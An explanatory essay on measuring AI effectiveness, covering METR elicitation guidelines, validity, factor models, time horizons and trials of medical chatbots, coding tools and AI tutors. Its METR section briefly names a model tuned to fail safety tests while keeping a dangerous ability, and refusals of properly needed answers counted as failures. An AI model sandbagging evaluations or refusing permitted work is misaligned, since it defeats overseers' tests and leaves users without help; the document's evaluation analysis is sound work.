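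Most people fall somewhere in between. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a checker reads the answers in order and takes the first that looks right. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, each attempt has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% chance of producing a right answer that is accepted and a 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% chance of producing a wrong one that is accepted.

| Who chooses from the ten answers | Chance of ending up with a right one |
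|---|---|
| An automatic test that makes no mistakes | 97% |
| The imperfect checker | 66% |
| Someone choosing at random | 30% |

More attempts barely help when the checker is imperfect, because 27 out of every 41 answers it accepts are right however many the model produces. Checking also takes time, so if a doctor needs longer to read ten summaries of a patient's notes than to write one, the 97% is no use to them even if they never make a mistake.

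In the AISI experiments, McFadyen and colleagues similarly let models submit up to 999 answers in one run and, on most benchmarks, counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models learned after each submission whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain includes tasks where a model submitted a right answer and later replaced it with a wrong one.

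In the runs without feedback, scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. The researchers consider scoring only one answer in this way arguably closer to real use. A small pilot suggests that a second model could choose among the answers and recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. If a developer builds such a selector into the product, users benefit without checking the answers themselves, and the evaluator should test the product with the selector included.

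### The most a model can do and what users get

Safety tests are meant to measure the most a model can do. In its guidelines for such tests, METR (2024) gives three main reasons for measuring this upper limit. Someone may improve a model after stealing it or downloading an openly released copy. If enough people use a model, some may find prompts that the evaluators missed. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the dangerous ability.

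Under METR's guidelines, evaluators first run the model on practice tasks, find out why it fails and fix what they can. They then run it on a separate set of test tasks. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, and lets evaluators correct such failures even during the final test, or count them as successes. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. An effectiveness test should treat some of the same failures differently.

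| What went wrong | METR's safety test | A test of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused on ethical grounds | Fix, or count as a success | Failure, if the user properly needed an answer |
| It submitted unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix, or count as a success | Failure, if the users' version does this too |
| The test software cut off the instructions | Fix, or count as a success | Rerun, unless the users' software has the same fault |
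| It reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Failure, after a serious effort on the practice tasks | Failure |

Too little elicitation in a safety test can make a dangerous model look safe, while too much in an effectiveness test can make a mediocre product look effective. A developer therefore can't advertise the success rate from a safety report as what customers will get. That rate isn't a true maximum either, because another team may later find a better elicitation method, so METR recommends adding a safety margin.

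An effectiveness test needs to use a typical user's configuration, and there may be more than one typical configuration. Suppose the medicines checker finds 90% of mistakes when a hospital's software connects it to a drug database, but 60% when a nurse pastes a letter into an ordinary chatbot. The hospital should rely on the 90% figure only if it installs the database version.

The 30-point difference is still useful because it suggests that the hospital could gain a lot from better software without waiting for a better model. If the nurse's result had been 88%, the hospital would have little reason to pay for the connection.

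One model may need detailed instructions for a task that another does well with a single sentence. An evaluator comparing their capabilities should give each model the prompt that suits it best, but a buyer whose staff will type one sentence should compare the models using one-sentence prompts. Both comparisons measure only the models' output, so an evaluator would need trials with users to find out whether people do better work with a model. Both are also valid only if the test measures the ability it is named after, a property called construct validity.

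### Configuration as dose

An effectiveness claim for a model could include the configuration tested, just as Wegovy's includes the dose. Anyone using a different configuration would then need a reason to expect a similar result.

The token budget most closely resembles a drug dose. AISI's curves look much like dose-response curves for drugs, with HealthBench scores levelling off at a low token budget and scores on several other benchmarks still rising at a high one. More tokens cost more money and take more time, so the best budget isn't necessarily the largest. There can even be something like an overdose, as when a model keeps working after reaching a good health answer and ends with a worse one.

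A dose is a single quantity, however, while a configuration has many parts with no natural order. The parts also affect each other. For example, a large budget may do little for a model that can't check its work. Testing three doses of a drug can give a fair idea of the effects of the doses in between, but testing three prompts is much less useful for predicting how a fourth will perform.

Prompts fit the comparison with medical treatment worst. A doctor sets the dose, but chatbot users write a new prompt each time. The prompt also contains both the instructions and the facts of the case, so a patient who forgets to mention a symptom changes what would be, in the comparison, both the treatment and the medical history. A developer can limit this variation by building a form that asks for the relevant facts. For an open chatbot, an evaluator would have to test prompts that real users wrote,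 including the bad ones.

A dose also stays the same from year to year, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name or any setting the user sees. AISI reports that newer models do better on average but worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Replacing the model is therefore more like switching drugs than adjusting a dose. A hospital that relies on a chatbot to check medicines would want to test it on that task again after an update, even if the new version scores higher overall.

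## Is general capability a measurable property?

Testing every task again after every update takes a lot of work. If one underlying ability determined how well models did on most tasks, a hospital could check the new version's score for that ability and skip most of the retesting. A developer could also base a general effectiveness claim on it, much as shared tumour biology supported a single approval of pembrolizumab for many cancers. Both uses would first require evidence that tests measure such an ability and that it predicts success on untested tasks.

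### What makes a test valid

Suppose a country licensed drivers on a multiple-choice test alone. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The licensing test would have little construct validity, because someone could memorise the answers without sitting in a car. *Content validity* is how fully the questions cover that property, so a test with nothing on night driving has a gap even if every question is good. *Criterion validity* is how well the scores match an outcome people care about, such as crashes in the first year. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines construct and content validity similarly for AI tests and adds *external validity*, which is whether a finding holds outside the experiment.

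A test can have predictive validity without construct validity, meaning that its scores predict outcomes but don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Insurers can use a driver's age to predict crashes, for example, but age is not a measure of driving skill. A general AI score might likewise predict many outcomes without measuring an ability.

Psychologists assess construct validity partly by checking which tests agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), applies this to AI. Two maths tests should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than either does with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If the history quiz agrees with them just as well, the results give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, but they give some support for a general one.

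### One ability behind many scores

The simplest mathematical version of this idea is the factor model:

x(i, j) = L(j) × a(i) + e(i, j)

Here x(i, j) is the score of model i on test j, and a(i) is the model's ability. L(j) is the test's loading, meaning how strongly its scores depend on that ability, and e(i, j) is error, which covers everything else, including luck and quirks of the test. Researchers can't observe a(i) directly, so they estimate abilities and loadings jointly from how scores on different tests rise and fall together.

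Suppose a coding test has a loading of 0.9 and a triage test a loading of 0.3, with scores and ability measured in standard deviations from the average model. A model one standard deviation above average in ability should score 0.9 standard deviations above average on coding but only 0.3 on triage. The squared loading is the share of the variance in a test's scores that ability explains, which is 81% for coding and 9% for triage.

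If most tests had high loadings, evaluators could run a few of them and predict how an AI model would rank on the rest. This would save a lot of work but would not support a general effectiveness claim. The factor model describes differences from the average, so it could hold even if every AI model were dangerously bad at triage. A new task also has an unknown loading, and finding it requires either scores on that task or a good argument that the task resembles an old one.

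A dominant factor does not have to be an ability, either. Large cities have more dentists, bakeries and burglaries than small ones, so a factor analysis of those counts would find one dominant factor, population.

### What 4,395 models show

Kearns looked for a general factor in the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for older models, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Models that did well on one set usually did well on others. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means two sets rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

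In a standard factor model with five factors, one accounted for 72% of the variation that the five explained together. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in data from the same leaderboard and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspects that the factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, which accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

Kearns's own version, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the abilities and replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The curve starts at the score for random guessing and flattens near 100%. With these changes, three large factors appear instead of one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

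That conclusion is too strong. Kearns found almost the same three factors when using the S-shaped curve without including model size, so the curve seems to have split the general factor. All three factors also rise with size, so they probably rise together, and a general ability could still lie behind them. A link with size doesn't rule out an ability either, since bigger models may simply be more capable.

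Kearns then tested this method against two others on unseen data. Kearns withheld each set of questions in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 sets, used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld set to learn how it related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. One rival method used only model size, as the original scaling laws do. The other, observational scaling laws, replaces size with a few summary scores chosen to capture as much of the variation in benchmark results as possible.

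| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single set of questions. The gap between those two rows and the last is more informative, because if the estimated abilities were only a proxy for size, they shouldn't predict so much better than size itself.

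The data have limits. Kearns's count of 4,395 overstates how many distinct models there were, because Kearns dropped only those with missing results, while Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, partly because its tests didn't assess the ability to act as an agent. "Unseen" here means another set of puzzles from the same collection, on which most models' scores were already known.

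### The estimate depends on a theory

Suppose a nurse asks a model for the dose in a French discharge letter and gets the wrong answer. The model may be bad at French or pharmacology. An evaluator has to decide which skills the question requires before treating the failure as evidence of weakness in either.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation relies on a theory of capability, usually without stating it. The most common theory treats capability as the average score. Item response theory, which many adaptive school exams use, also accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Other theories divide capability into skills, and the evaluator has to specify whether a question requires all of them or just one.

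One study applied four theories to the answers of seven open models on eight language tasks. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way, although one model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions. The results of the two skill-based theories differed more. In one, poor film recommendations could only be evidence of weak social reasoning, while the other also allowed for a lack of world knowledge and gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

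Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state on a published card what a higher score means, how the tasks are related, which conditions they held fixed, and whether another plausible theory would change the result. They consider the objection that a benchmark only has to predict real outcomes. They reply that outcomes can be the final test, but an explicit theory makes clear what the benchmark is predicting.

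The objection seems right for a hospital with good results on its own French letters, because the hospital can act on the error rate without explaining it. The theory matters when the hospital wants to move on to Spanish letters, because errors caused by weak knowledge of pharmacology would recur there, while errors caused by weak French might not.

### From a score to a decision

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) argues that validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, rather than to the test. A score supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions, so the evaluator should state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

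They break long inferences into standard steps. The table applies four of these steps to a hypothetical model that correctly answers 90% of the questions in a medicines exam.

| Step | Conclusion | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would get about 90% on new questions of the same kind | It saw the exam questions in training |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other medicines tests | Its score falls when the wording changes |
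| Conceptualisation | It can check medicines | Real letters contain gaps and contradictions |
| Decision | The hospital should use it | Missed overdoses cost more than false alarms |

One weak step is enough to undermine the conclusion. For a claim about a hidden capability, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to other capabilities. They acknowledge that psychologists have struggled for decades to provide such a theory for humans.

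Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up well on several other image tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere.

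An effectiveness claim usually needs more than a ranking. A hospital can use a ranking to decide which model to try first, but not to find out whether the best one misses fewer errors than the pharmacist does now, or how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature.

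### Time horizons and the user who needs 99%

METR's time horizon is an attempt at a more meaningful unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. A horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new evaluations of public models and concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

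METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

It is easy to see why from the usual form of such a curve:

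p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As a hypothetical example, if h is 20 hours and the 80% horizon is 5 hours, then b is 1 and success reaches 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If the 80% horizon were 4 hours instead, the 99% figure would halve to about 6 minutes. Both 99% figures would be extrapolated from the curve without using tasks on which anyone had observed 99% success.

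A user who needs 99% reliability learns very little from a 50% time horizon. But that user's task may be one the model does reliably. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company with one recurring task could test the agent on it repeatedly to find out which group the task belongs to. METR runs each task six times, which is enough to estimate an average across many tasks. It is not enough to establish 99% reliability on one task, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all six runs more than half the time.

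The horizon also depends on the tasks and people METR chose. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that these tasks are tidier than most paid work, that horizons vary greatly between fields, and that the human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

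*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examined uncertainty in the human times. The estimated doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The trend is therefore better evidence of progress than any single horizon is of what a buyer will get.

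### When models outgrow the test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's earlier set of tasks was nearly saturated in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

When models saturate a benchmark, the usual remedy is a harder test, which takes time to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AISI and elsewhere, tries another approach. It keeps only questions that the top models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and collects newer models' full working on the ones they got right. A language model then compares pairs of these transcripts and judges which came from the more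 capable model. Since every answer is correct, the judge has to rely on how the models reached their answers.

The researchers used these judgements to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. This baseline is easy to beat, and the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Still, correct answers seem to contain information that their marks don't capture.

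The method failed when a new kind of model appeared, which is when a buyer would most want a reliable prediction. In early 2025, developers released the first models in the study that reasoned at length before answering. On maths, the average error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for the other new ones, because the judge badly underestimated the reasoning models. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only roughly halved the error.

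### The same accuracy with different guesses

A single score can also combine behaviours that users would want to keep separate, such as guessing and admitting ignorance when a model doesn't know an answer.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and differ only in how often they guess, wrongly, on the other 40. (All the figures are invented.)

| Result | Guesses 5% of the time | Guesses 60% of the time |
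|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 24 |
| Questions declined | 38 | 16 |
| Share of given answers that are right | 97% | 71% |

Both models score 60% on a test that counts only right answers. But the model that guesses more gives 12 times as many wrong answers, which matters most to people who can't check them.

Kearns's general factor could not have included differences in how often models guess, because the software that scored the puzzles took whichever option a model rated most probable, so no model could decline to answer. Guessing is also partly a tendency that a developer can change through training or instructions without changing what the model knows. A general ability score would need to be reported with a separate guessing rate, measured in the configuration that people use.

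### How far broad scores predict

General scores do predict a lot about how models perform on other tests. Kearns reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) summarised 77 models' results on seven benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation. With three components, they used only the scores of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside those benchmarks, and their predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training computation. Earlier researchers had thought that ability on some of these tasks appeared suddenly and unpredictably. Together with the stable rankings on ImageNet, this is good evidence that a model with much higher general scores will usually do better on a similar new test.

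The evidence is much weaker for work that doesn't resemble a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from a general index of benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Different ways of measuring the tasks may explain part of the gap, but even a much smaller error would matter to an employer deciding what to delegate.

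METR's November results also suggest that success on checkable tasks doesn't carry over well to tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that a model can have a high general score and still perform poorly on a particular kind of work. They don't refute a general factor, because the models with the highest general scores may still have done best on both tasks.

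The hospital could use general scores to choose which models to test. To skip the test after an update, it would need to know how strongly success at checking medicines depends on general ability. It could estimate that only from the results of many models on the same letters, and a single hospital will probably have tried two or three models. A group of hospitals that shared its letters and results could collect enough data, but would still have to watch for a new kind of model that didn't fit the pattern.

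## From capability to benefit for users

Even if a model finds most of the mistakes in a group of hospitals' letters, the pharmacists who use it may still miss as many as they would without it. They might paste in half a letter, dismiss a correct warning, or spend so long on false alarms that they rush the next case. *Benefit in use* is the change a model makes to an outcome people care about, compared with what the same people would have achieved without it. The best way to measure it is a trial that assigns the model to people at random, because people who choose to use AI tend to differ from those who don't.

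### Ten medical scenarios

According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), models did far better alone than with users in the largest such study of medical decisions by the public. The study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by Bean, Payne and colleagues, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to handle as though they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

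The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model: GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314), which can search the internet. The 301 people in the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

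| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

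The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people using models. If about a third of answers in the model groups were right, a little under half would be right in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the best action.

The top row may exaggerate the contrast a little, because an answer counted as right if it included at least one relevant condition. This rule favors longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. It can't explain why the control group beat the others, unless its members wrote much longer lists.

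These results come from models that people used between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. The participants were also healthy enough to sit at a computer and read about someone else's symptoms. Real patients may be more frightened, but they also know their own symptoms better than a stranger's.

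### Where the right answers were lost

The table suggests that the loss happened in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often when participants described the case than when the models received the whole scenario. Second, even when a model did mention one, many participants left it out of their answers.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask patients for missing details, but these models often didn't ask.

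Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking at random.

The models caused some of the failures. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. One user trusted a model because it "seemed pretty confident". Users can therefore trust the same product too much or too little, and a developer who makes the model sound more confident may reduce under-trust but increase over-trust.

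Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. mivision (2026), an eye care trade magazine, quotes the trial's senior author, Adam Mahdi, comparing the testing that AI needs to clinical trials of new medicines.

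Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### Experienced developers and lost time

Checking a model's work takes time, and software is a good field for measuring this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large, mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. From February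 to June 2025, they mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI-equipped code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

An S of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time. After adjustment for the tasks' difficulty, S was +0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A customer survey would therefore have wrongly indicated that AI saved time.

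Screen recordings showed that developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI and the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects. A newcomer to the same code might have saved time. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which AI reduced completion times for artificial tasks by 21% and 56%.

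METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It included ten of the original developers.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

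Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A drug trial would have the same problem if the patients most likely to benefit refused to join because they might get the placebo. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

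METR concludes that AI tools probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The slowdown is therefore good evidence of how early-2025 tools affected experienced developers working on code they knew well, but poor evidence of what a developer would gain today.

### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually run automatic tests on a model's program, but a program can pass these tests without being ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. It passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none usable as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation.

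The reviewers estimated that those four would need 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task in the set. If those estimates are right, repairing the agent's draft would still have saved time, so poor drafts alone don't explain the slowdown. But the estimates are rough, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four actual maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure,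 so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style or broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. METR does not take this as a limit on the models' ability, because each model had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the work after a review. Better prompting might solve many of the problems. The study therefore shows how far a test score can overstate the usefulness of a first draft, but it provides less evidence about what a developer and a model can achieve together.

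Relins and Birks point out that measurement should be easiest in software, because a computer can check the result. Police summaries, which have no settled standard of correctness, are even harder to measure.

### Two trials of AI tutors

The trials so far concern very different work, but results can also vary within a single named use. Two trials of AI tutors in school maths found effects of quite different sizes.

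Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. The researchers randomly chose 24 of 48 maths classes to use Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, which teachers planned, students worked with Gemini in pairs and then joined a discussion led by the teacher. The other classes had their usual lessons, but their teachers received the same training so that it couldn't explain a difference in results. An outside company wrote and ran the maths tests.

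Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true difference could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,763 enrolled students, of whom 1,637 took the final test.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole year groups to use the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. The other year groups continued with their usual sessions, which often included other maths software. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low found that this was about what Khan Academy achieves without an AI tutor, but that comparison relies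 on non-randomised studies from elsewhere, and the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

The students seldom used the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. LA School Report reports a similar result from a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme, in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected two 30-minute sessions.

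| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 7 and 8, all abilities | Grades 6 to 8, below grade level |
| How they met the tutor | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Alone, by clicking during practice |
| Comparator | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software |
| Endpoint | Independent maths test | District's standard maths test |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

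These figures can't be averaged into a general effect of AI tutoring. A standard deviation measures the spread of scores within one group of students, so it represents a different amount of maths in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee. The studies also compare tutoring with different alternatives, and a tutor can help more where the alternative is a crowded class than where it is a small remedial group with good software.

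Differences between the students may also help explain why the two trials had different results. In Sierra Leone, the benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in a student's starting score. If that relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. The Tennessee programme, which was for students who were behind, had a similar effect. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to expect students in a remedial class to benefit as much as the average student did in Sierra Leone.

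An AI tutor can also improve students' work while they use it but leave them less able to work alone. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, then did worse in exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. Whether a tutor looks effective or harmful can therefore depend on which endpoint is measured.

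Even a single trial can produce more than one defensible figure. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a student who actively participated for the whole second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the site's founder, chooses to "anchor on" that number. It is relevant to a student who will stay in the programme all year. A school district should plan on the smaller figure, because many of the students it offers the programme to will not stay all year.

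### What is different about a trial of AI

Medical researchers have long experience of running trials, but an AI system can change during a trial, and people in the control group may be able to use it free on their phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, adapts established methods to such problems. It sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four concern kinds of validity: whether the endpoint measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, where else the result applies, and whether the statistics are strong enough. The fifth is that researchers should publish enough for others to check and repeat the work.

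The trials above provide examples of the main threats specific to AI.

| Threat | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The control group uses AI anyway | Three breaches in 54 screen recordings from METR's first trial | Monitor use |
| Effects spread between groups | Possible in Sierra Leone, where classes with and without Gemini shared a school | Randomise whole classes, schools or teams |
| The model changes | Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks in Sierra Leone | Fix the version and watch for changes |
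| People don't follow their assignment | One developer in METR's second trial finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI | Monitor compliance |

Fixing the version makes sense when evaluating a particular configuration. Google and Fab AI let theirs change, arguing that an ordinary classroom would also use the latest version. Their comparison is still fair because classes were randomly assigned to have Gemini or not. But the result applies to a mixture of two models, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. The interface can also change during a trial. In January 2026, partway through the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically instead of waiting for a click.

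The guidelines also set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect. If the AI did nothing, a result at least as large would occur by luck less than once in 200 trials. The Sierra Leone result had a p-value of 0.029, or about once in 34, so it would count only as weaker evidence. METR's original slowdown would also miss the threshold, since its interval began at 2%, close to zero. With the stricter threshold, a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

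The guidelines suggest reporting who took part, what access they had, the outcome, the comparator, the period and the size of the effect in a single sentence. For the Sierra Leone study, this might be: "Assigning maths classes in 12 schools to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks raised test scores by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with usual lessons." Readers would then be unlikely to mistake the result for evidence about a student using Gemini alone at home.

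No one has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research, and the paper presents them only as a starting point.

### Are trials too slow?

Developers replace models within months, so a trial may describe a product that no longer exists. The guidelines acknowledge that AI changes too fast for traditional experiments to keep up. By the time *Nature Medicine* published the Oxford trial in February 2026, its data were 16 months old.

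But most of that delay came after the trial. Bean and colleagues collected all their data in under eight weeks. METR published its first developer trial in July 2025, about a month after the work ended. Developers and researchers could publish a short report first and go through journal review later, as Google and Fab AI did.

Short trials can miss later changes. In Tennessee, the gains came mostly in the second year, when students practised more, so an eight-week trial might have found no gain. In Sierra Leone, a gain found after eight weeks may fade by the following year.

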